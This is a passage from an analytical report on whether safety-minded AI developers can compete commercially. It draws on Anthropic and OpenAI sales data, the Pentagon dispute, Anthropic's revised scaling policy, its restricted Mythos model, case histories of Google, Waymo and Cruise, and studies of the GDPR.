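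Wealth probably explains more of that gap, since Denmark, Finland and Sweden are much richer than Poland and Romania. The mix of industries matters too. In the United States, about 14 percent of retailers used AI, while *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the rate at 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Across finance and insurance as a whole, 33.9 percent of firms used AI, well above the national rate, so heavy regulation doesn't necessarily keep an industry from adopting it. But finance is largely office work that AI can do, which may explain its high rate even if regulation contributed nothing.

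## Market evidence: Anthropic's sales and its dropped promise to pause

The sales of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the nearest thing to a market test of a reputation for caution, because they record what people paid for rather than what they told surveys they would buy. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, states that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors have to weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

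If Anthropic sells well, its reputation for safety at least doesn't drive customers away. Its sales are much weaker evidence about whether a slower developer can compete, unless Anthropic really has been slower than its rivals.

### Anthropic's lead over OpenAI

Ramp, an American company that handles card and invoice payments for businesses, tracks what share of its clients pay each AI developer. Its report *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* found that 34.4 percent paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. This was Anthropic's first lead, and its share a year earlier was about 9 percent, according to a summary on daily.dev. In October the shares were 44.8 percent for Anthropic and 40.6 percent for OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

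That would double the lead, but the April and October figures may not be comparable. *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, gives shares of 41 and 39 percent for May. Both companies are unlikely to have gained almost seven points in one month, so Ramp probably revised its figures over the summer.

Ramp's sample is also limited mostly to American companies, and it records whether they pay a developer, not how much, as The Decoder points out. OpenAI objected that its large corporate deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*. Ramp does count invoices, but only those its clients pay through Ramp.

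Customer counts don't show how unevenly spending is distributed. Kharazian calculates that 1 percent of businesses, or about 500 in a sample of 50,000, supply 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of them are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services.

Many businesses that chose Anthropic, the safety-minded supplier, also paid its competitor OpenAI. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI, while the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, or half of those that paid for AI. Kharazian had earlier put the overlap at 16 percent in *Anthropic's breakout month*, up from 8 percent a year before.

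Anthropic's lead is larger in revenue. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The Next Web put OpenAI's revenue for the quarter at $10 billion. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates what businesses spend on connecting their own software to AI models. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, but the other figures also show Anthropic ahead.

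| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp's businesses that paid, April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| Ramp's businesses that paid, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Business spending on model access, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40% | 27% |
| Business spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |

Part of the revenue gap comes from accounting. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic can record $100 of revenue (gross) or $80 (net). According to an analysis cited in Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, Anthropic has reported some of these sales gross while its peers report them net. But net reporting would bring Anthropic's $17 billion down to $10 billion only if the cloud companies kept 41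 percent of all its revenue, including revenue from sales they had no part in. The accounting difference probably narrows the lead without removing it.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It mainly blamed computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, Anthropic had an operating profit of about $2.6 billion, or 15 percent of revenue. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but it's hard to argue from them that spending on safety has made Anthropic the weaker business.

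### Predictability or coding ability

VentureBeat, a technology news site, credited safety for Anthropic's success with customers in an article written when the company had 40 percent of business spending on models. The site argued that companies chose Claude because it was more predictable, not because it was smarter. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 a month after GPT-5.1, and a firm with thousands of employees on standard workflows has to adjust those workflows whenever a model starts to behave differently. In VentureBeat's view, the tests Anthropic uses to catch deception also catch erratic behaviour, so safety work makes the product more dependable.

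VentureBeat supports this with testimonials. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that gave Claude to 2,500 developers, said that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs". The company also reported developing features 20 to 30 percent faster. That would have been a good reason to buy even from a supplier that was careless about safety. The article includes no measurement of whether Claude's behaviour changed less from version to version than GPT's did.

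Menlo Ventures concludes that "money follows capability", even though it has reason to praise Anthropic's caution. Coding is the largest market for AI applications, at $34 billion out of $77.3 billion, and sales of the AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. According to daily.dev's summary, Kharazian credits Anthropic's rise to a strategy of winning technical customers first.

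Events in 2026 help to separate the explanations a little. Ramp reported that Claude's users had frequent outages, usage limits and worse results in the weeks before Anthropic passed OpenAI. Anthropic's share still rose by 3.8 points in April, despite this unpredictable service. Its revenue growth then slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown with a period when Claude compared less well with its rivals. Users disliked several versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main model lines, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic was known for safety in both quarters, so that reputation can't explain the slowdown.

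This comparison is also imperfect. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip and issues with how Anthropic's Fable model retains data. If Anthropic lost customers over the data issues, that would be evidence that some buyers care about trust, though mainly about what happens to their own information.

In October, 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian thinks it could become "the next Anthropic" and attributes its rise to a strong coding product and a popular agent, without mentioning safety.

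Coding ability therefore probably accounts for most of Anthropic's growth, and dependability for a smaller part. The two are hard to separate because a coding agent that ignores instructions or hides its mistakes is worse at coding, so safety research that fixes those faults improves the product. But no sales figure shows customers paying extra for safeguards that mainly protect other people, such as filters against biological weapons. Ramp could learn more by checking whether banks and hospitals stayed with Anthropic more often than software start-ups did while Claude was losing ground.

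### The Pentagon dispute

A public dispute with the US government reminded customers of the limits Anthropic places on Claude's use. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February Anthropic refused.

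President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) describes the label as historically reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

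Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse wrote in late November that the court probably would (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

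In March, Anthropic's finance chief told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work were at risk, and that the total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. Its lawyer said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing and that a financial company had paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Anthropic was asking the court for urgent help, so it had good reason to stress the damage.

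New customers outnumbered any that Anthropic lost. Booth reports that Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, ahead of ChatGPT. Ramp (2026) reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by more than 6 percentage points in March. Its figures imply that the share rose from about 24 percent in February to 34 percent in April. That is 5 points a month, compared with fewer than 2 a month over the previous nine months. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

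Either of two new Anthropic models could have produced much of the spring's growth, even without the dispute. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by early February, and Menlo Ventures dates the boom in AI agents to the launch of Opus 4.5 the previous November. The app ranking is better evidence of public sympathy, because it changed within days of the refusal, but people who download a free app don't necessarily pay for anything. Ramp says customers have turned against both Anthropic and OpenAI over policy positions, so some buyers evidently care about those positions.

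The episode shows that a developer can refuse a powerful customer and keep growing very fast. The refusal didn't require Anthropic to slow down, though, since the dispute concerned the use of models it had already built. The episode also revealed a risk that Technopolis Group leaves out of its argument for the third path. The limits that reassured some customers made Anthropic look to the Pentagon like a supplier that might interfere with its operations, and the government could punish the company for them. Anthropic still warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases however the litigation ends, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

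### The promise to pause

On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The new version dropped the promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's explanation of the change doesn't mention the Pentagon.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required it to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model passed a threshold of dangerous capability. If the company couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. The third level is mainly meant to prevent people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated it in May 2025, with filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. The company left the higher levels largely undefined.

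The promise had an exception that grew broader over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The company could therefore drop its safeguards just when keeping them would have put it at a disadvantage.

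Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will maintain at least the third-level protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It will also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. It now recommends that the industry have security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model. It also recommends that, once models reach certain thresholds, developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm hasn't become significantly more likely. Anthropic will go further if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This is close to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader can wait but a firm that is behind keeps racing.

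Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for dropping its promise to pause. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't confidently call it safe, but the results didn't prove it was dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results were. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness. Finally, no single company could reach the highest level of security, which Anthropic quotes the research organisation RAND as judging "currently not possible".

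Williams and Freund report two further arguments. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it could fall behind less responsible developers and lose its ability to do safety research. The old rules also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Their first reaction was "rather negative". They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to too much danger but justifies release anyway won't cause the same alarm. A real pause would also have been a believable warning to everyone else, because Anthropic would have had to make a sacrifice to give it. Many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Other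 companies may now weaken their own policies, and Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

They came to a more favourable view after closer study. They had never thought a pause likely, and the escape clause had already made the pause conditional. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and its Risk Reports also cover models it uses only internally if they could add significant danger. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they add that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei has since called for limits on all frontier developers.

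The defence is reasonable as far as Anthropic's honesty goes, but it is bad news for the third path. It amounts to admitting that a safety-minded company under competitive pressure could not be relied on to keep the promise that would most hurt its business. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to follow a firm that binds itself to caution. Anthropic's promise was never a good test of this, because it was conditional and the company could rewrite it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and 11 companies have now done so. They copied documents and some safeguards, but there is no sign that they slowed down.

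Anthropic has the beginnings of an independent overseer in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Under version 3.0, the trust and the board must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because doing so would add little to the danger competitors already create. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

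### Whether Anthropic was slower

Anthropic has delayed or restricted a few models, but it has generally not been a slow developer. VentureBeat had praised the company for its stability, yet it released five versions of Opus in under a year: 4.5 in November 2025, then 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 by the end of the following October. It also released Fable in that period. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. It said the safeguards it introduced came "at reasonable costs".

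Anthropic's success therefore shows that a safety reputation can attract customers at the frontier, but it doesn't show that a slower developer can stay there. Anthropic had one of the best coding models when its sales took off, and its growth weakened when competitors caught up. Ramp calls the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools minimal, so customers could leave easily. A developer that fell several months behind would have to keep them by reputation alone, which Anthropic has never had to try.

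According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept independent evaluators inside the company even if its rivals don't, but it will take other steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry does. Its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable threat in a prospectus, so the warning may be exaggerated. Still, Anthropic, the best-known safety-minded developer, doesn't seem to believe that its reputation would protect it if it fell behind.

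## Case histories: developers that released later than rivals

Some developers had a working product and held it back while a competitor released one. Because these developers did release later, their histories can show whether a company that waits loses its market and whether it can win that market back, which Anthropic's sales figures can't show. Their reasons for waiting and their results vary widely.

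### Google and LaMDA

Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021. The next year, it let a limited group try narrow versions but did not open the system to the public. OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They feared answers that sounded right but were badly wrong.

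Google's caution was narrower than that of the third path. It was protecting its reputation for reliable answers, and it may also have been reluctant to disrupt a search business that brought in most of Alphabet's revenue.

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, when Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced its rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) describes staff questioning Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of Bard telling them that Bard was "not search".

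Google had said it was waiting because of the risk of mistakes like the one Bard made. The delay had not fixed the problem, so Google bore the disadvantages of a late release and was still embarrassed. A year later, it had to stop Bard's successor, Gemini, from generating images of people for about six months, after the chatbot produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Technopolis Group would call this a "stop-start" deployment, although Google had waited a long time before rushing.

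Google has since recovered its technical position, and its Gemini 4 models led the Arena ranking in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports results for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on seven tests. Carbon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on four of them, but beat Anthropic's own Fable 5.2 on only one, a test of business workflows. Anthropic chose the tests, and OpenAI now has a stronger version of Astra, but Google is clearly competing at the frontier again. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already declared a "code red" over Google's progress, the phrase Google's managers had reportedly used about ChatGPT three years earlier.

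Google found it harder to win back users than to regain the technical lead. In October 2025 it reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app, while OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Few companies had the resources to try to catch up as Google did. It had enormous profits, designed its own AI chips and could put Gemini in front of billions of people through its search engine and Android phones.

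### The Claude that Anthropic kept back in 2022

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided to keep testing the chatbot internally to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. ChatGPT came out about three months later. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, seven to nine months after finishing it and three and a half months after ChatGPT.

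Amodei has since called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", NDTV reports. Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars, but that figure depends on a guess about how a 50-person company would have handled sudden worldwide success. OpenAI had Microsoft's money and data centres, while Anthropic might have struggled to keep a popular chatbot running. Still, being first seems to have mattered in itself. Google, which was richer than either company, also opened its chatbot to the public in March 2023 and still had fewer users than ChatGPT more than two years later.

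In Gan's contest formula, a lag of three and a half months would lower a lab's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 percent to about 43. Releasing first seems to have mattered more than that in the consumer chatbot market, although one outcome can't test a probability. Gan's model describes labs racing towards very advanced research systems, where habit and a famous name might matter less than they do for chatbots.

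Amodei thinks that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay in releasing Claude. If Claude had come out in the summer and caused the same frenzy, the frenzy would have begun about three months earlier. The delay therefore slowed rivals by roughly three months at most, and possibly by almost nothing. Competitors that hear about an unreleased model can still speed up in response, and Amodei says that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful these models were. Testing a chatbot privately was also not the kind of credible commitment that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have in mind.

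Anthropic gained some credibility by releasing later. According to Perrigo, many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money and acclaim, and they gave Amodei's warnings more weight than those of other executives. Anthropic also closed the technical gap. By March 2024, a year after Claude's launch, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available model.

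Anthropic recovered by winning business customers after giving up the consumer market. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* describes Claude as the AI that many companies prefer to OpenAI's, and Anthropic has since passed OpenAI in business sales. Consumers are still much less familiar with Anthropic than with OpenAI, as the Morning Consult poll showed.

Two of Anthropic's founders have drawn nearly opposite lessons. Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which companies that take the risk do better in the market than those that hold back. Jack Clark, then the company's policy chief, told Perrigo that its essential bet was that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". If Clark is right, there is no dilemma, because caution is also in a company's own interest. Amodei still didn't sound sure of that in February 2026, when he said on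 a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things even harder, according to Fortune (2026).

### The restricted Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model again, this time as one of the industry's leaders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted maintainers to repair such software before attackers had similar tools. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others, and offered them up to $100 million of free use.

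In June Anthropic began selling the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable has safeguards that block dangerous requests, and anyone can buy it. Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it. The dates come from the company's own announcements, including *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to 11 partners and over 40 other organisations |
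| Early June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on public sale, while Mythos 5 stays restricted |
| 12 June | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models |
| November | Fable 5.2 goes on public sale, and vetted security and biology researchers get Mythos 5.2 |

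The public therefore waited nine weeks for the protected version, or twelve if the three days it was available before the suspension don't count. Eight months after the first announcement, Anthropic still sells the less protected version only to vetted customers.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was holding back, was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into an attack), with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.5 was therefore about four months of ordinary progress, and a nine-week wait used up around half of it.

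OpenAI answered within a week with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer security requests, and let people gain easier access by proving their identity (Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*). By early May it was selling GPT-5.5 to the public with stricter guardrails and offering vetted defenders a more permissive version. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a source who considered the permissive version roughly equal to Mythos. In a simulated attack on a company, Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI thinks many early comparisons understated Mythos's lead because they used an unfinished version of it or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

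OpenAI thus adopted the vetting but did not wait to sell its main model. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in June, when it began selling Fable 5. Each company moved closer to the other's approach, a greater degree of imitation than followed the first Claude. It is unclear how much of this was due to Anthropic's influence, because OpenAI had launched its identity-checking programme in February, before the Mythos announcement.

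Anthropic's sales grew rapidly while the model was off the market. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, had just passed $30 billion in early April, according to its announcement of a deal for more computing power. In May it passed $47 billion, according to its funding announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The public could buy a Mythos-class model on only about three days of the second quarter, yet revenue more than doubled. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on sale from the first day.

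These figures show that Anthropic didn't need Mythos to grow, not that restricting it helped sales. Customers were buying Opus and other models that were already among the best available. The restriction may also have cost Anthropic little revenue. Its expensive short-term contracts suggest that it was short of computing power, so serving Mythos to everyone might have displaced other sales. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for its developer, which is one reason some sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger.

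In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams. It deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, which annoyed programmers. The loss of ability outside the areas the filters cover seems small. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2, without some of the filters, scored 75.3 percent.

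It is less clear whether the head start made anyone safer. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious software flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. Anthropic had hoped for this, since a known flaw can be repaired. But the free credits also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

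### Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

Robotaxis allow a closer comparison, because two companies offered nearly the same service in the same city. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. It opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and added cities slowly. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and later gave it a target of $50 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

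In August 2023 a California commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was also expanding into several other cities. Days after the vote, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first public accounts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had also not shown it video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented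 safety information.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition.

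Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculated that they had about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That distance is still too short to compare deaths. The American average is about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so only one or two would be expected with human drivers. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

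Cruise is the strongest example here of haste destroying a business. Suppose the business was worth the $10 billion that General Motors had put into it, and that slower expansion would have cut the chance of losing it by ten percentage points. Going slower would then have been worth up to $1 billion in lost profit.

But speed was only part of what went wrong at Cruise. A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise might have kept its permits if it had told regulators everything on the first day. General Motors could have paid for a recovery but chose not to. Waymo had been developing the technology for four years when Cruise was founded, so its better record may owe as much to experience as to caution.

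Tesla is trying a faster approach. Its cars rely on cameras, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses, and it already builds cars by the million. If the software works, Tesla could expand much more quickly and cheaply than Waymo. It began carrying invited passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. In July its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that the service would reach half the American population by the end of the year. When the year ended, it still operated only in Austin and the San Francisco area, and the San Francisco cars had an employee behind the wheel. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee in the car. The service had grown much more slowly than Tesla announced, so the company had not yet tested whether it is possible to expand fast without accidents like Cruise's. If Tesla managed that,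 the case for Waymo's slower method would be considerably weaker.

### When a late developer could catch up

Money made the largest difference. The two clearest recoveries, Gemini and Waymo, both belong to Alphabet, an exceptionally rich company that could fund them for years before either had caught up or made a profit. Anthropic depended on investors and had raised more than $7 billion by the time of Perrigo's article. Amodei was then predicting that the cost of training a frontier model would soon rise from about $1 billion to $10 billion. A developer that waited without such backing might never have caught up. Mistral, or a new European laboratory, is in a weaker position than any of the companies that recovered.

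How easily customers could change supplier also mattered. A business that connects its software to an AI model can try a competitor's in an afternoon, and many pay for both. That let Anthropic sell to OpenAI's customers once it had a better coding model. Consumers could in principle switch just as easily, since most chatbots have a free version, but they had little reason to look for another when theirs already worked. Waymo's customers in San Francisco had no alternative except taxis with human drivers once Cruise had left.

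Accidents helped the slower company only when people could see them and somebody could act on them. A regulator could take Cruise off the road within weeks because Cruise needed a permit. OpenAI needed no permit to release ChatGPT, and users mostly tolerated its false answers. Google had been cautious, and its public error in 2023 hurt it because people held it to a higher standard.

These cases are a poor sample of what usually happens. Journalists write about companies that wait and become giants, or rush and collapse. If ten start-ups had held back a chatbot in 2022 and nine had closed, the survivor would be the famous one. Quick launches that caused no trouble and products that companies tested and quietly dropped as too risky also attract little attention.

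Robotaxis are also an unusually favourable setting for caution, because when a car injures someone, there is a victim, a time, a place, a recording and a single company to blame. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help write an attack on a hospital, investigators may never learn which model he used, or whether he needed one. Even Epoch AI, with public records from 21 organisations, couldn't determine how much of the rise in known software flaws came from Mythos. Developers of general AI are therefore unlikely to get credit for avoiding such an attack by waiting, and may not lose any customers if they contribute to one by releasing sooner.

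## Natural experiments: what binding rules did to firms and products

Economists can avoid relying on a few famous cases by studying thousands of firms at once, including the obscure ones. When a law binds some firms and not others, they compare how the two groups changed after it took effect. This method is called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (E_1 - E_0) - (U_1 - U_0),$$

where $E$ is the average outcome for firms under the law, $U$ is the average for firms outside it, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after. If investment fell by 10 percent in Europe and rose by 10 percent in America, the estimated effect is a fall of 20 percentage points. The estimate is only right if Europe would have kept pace with America without the law. If anything else changed on one side only, the method wrongly attributes that to the law too.

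The best-studied example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Firms need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and authorities can fine them up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR is a good precedent for the third path because lawmakers also hoped it would create trust and give Europe a single set of rules.

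### Apps, start-ups and cloud computing

The most alarming study of the GDPR has no control group, because the researchers could find no unaffected apps to compare. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent. Within a year, 42 percent of apps by EU developers left, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. Foreign developers may have left because the GDPR covers anyone with European users, or apps may have been leaving for some other reason.

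Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused the drop in the number of apps on its store. The company had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps, and the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store didn't drop in the same way. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave as other apps, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

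The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was about as large on Apple's store. It also matters more to users than the exits do, since the apps that left had only about 3 percent of total usage. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had developed. The law probably deterred some products, but the study can't establish how many.

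Research on venture capital offers a clearer comparison. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman that compared deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26 percent relative to the United States. The fall was 31 percent for ventures that relied more on data and 30 percent for those no more than three years old. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so part of it may have been temporary.

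Jin and Wagman, working with two other economists, later made a stricter comparison in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), which also compared industries more and less exposed to data rules. A general decline in Europe's appeal to investors should have hurt both kinds of industry, so this comparison would remove its effect. They still found a 19 percent relative decline in funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. This result is narrower than the 26 percent, since it concerns one type of deal, but it is more convincing evidence that the GDPR caused the decline.

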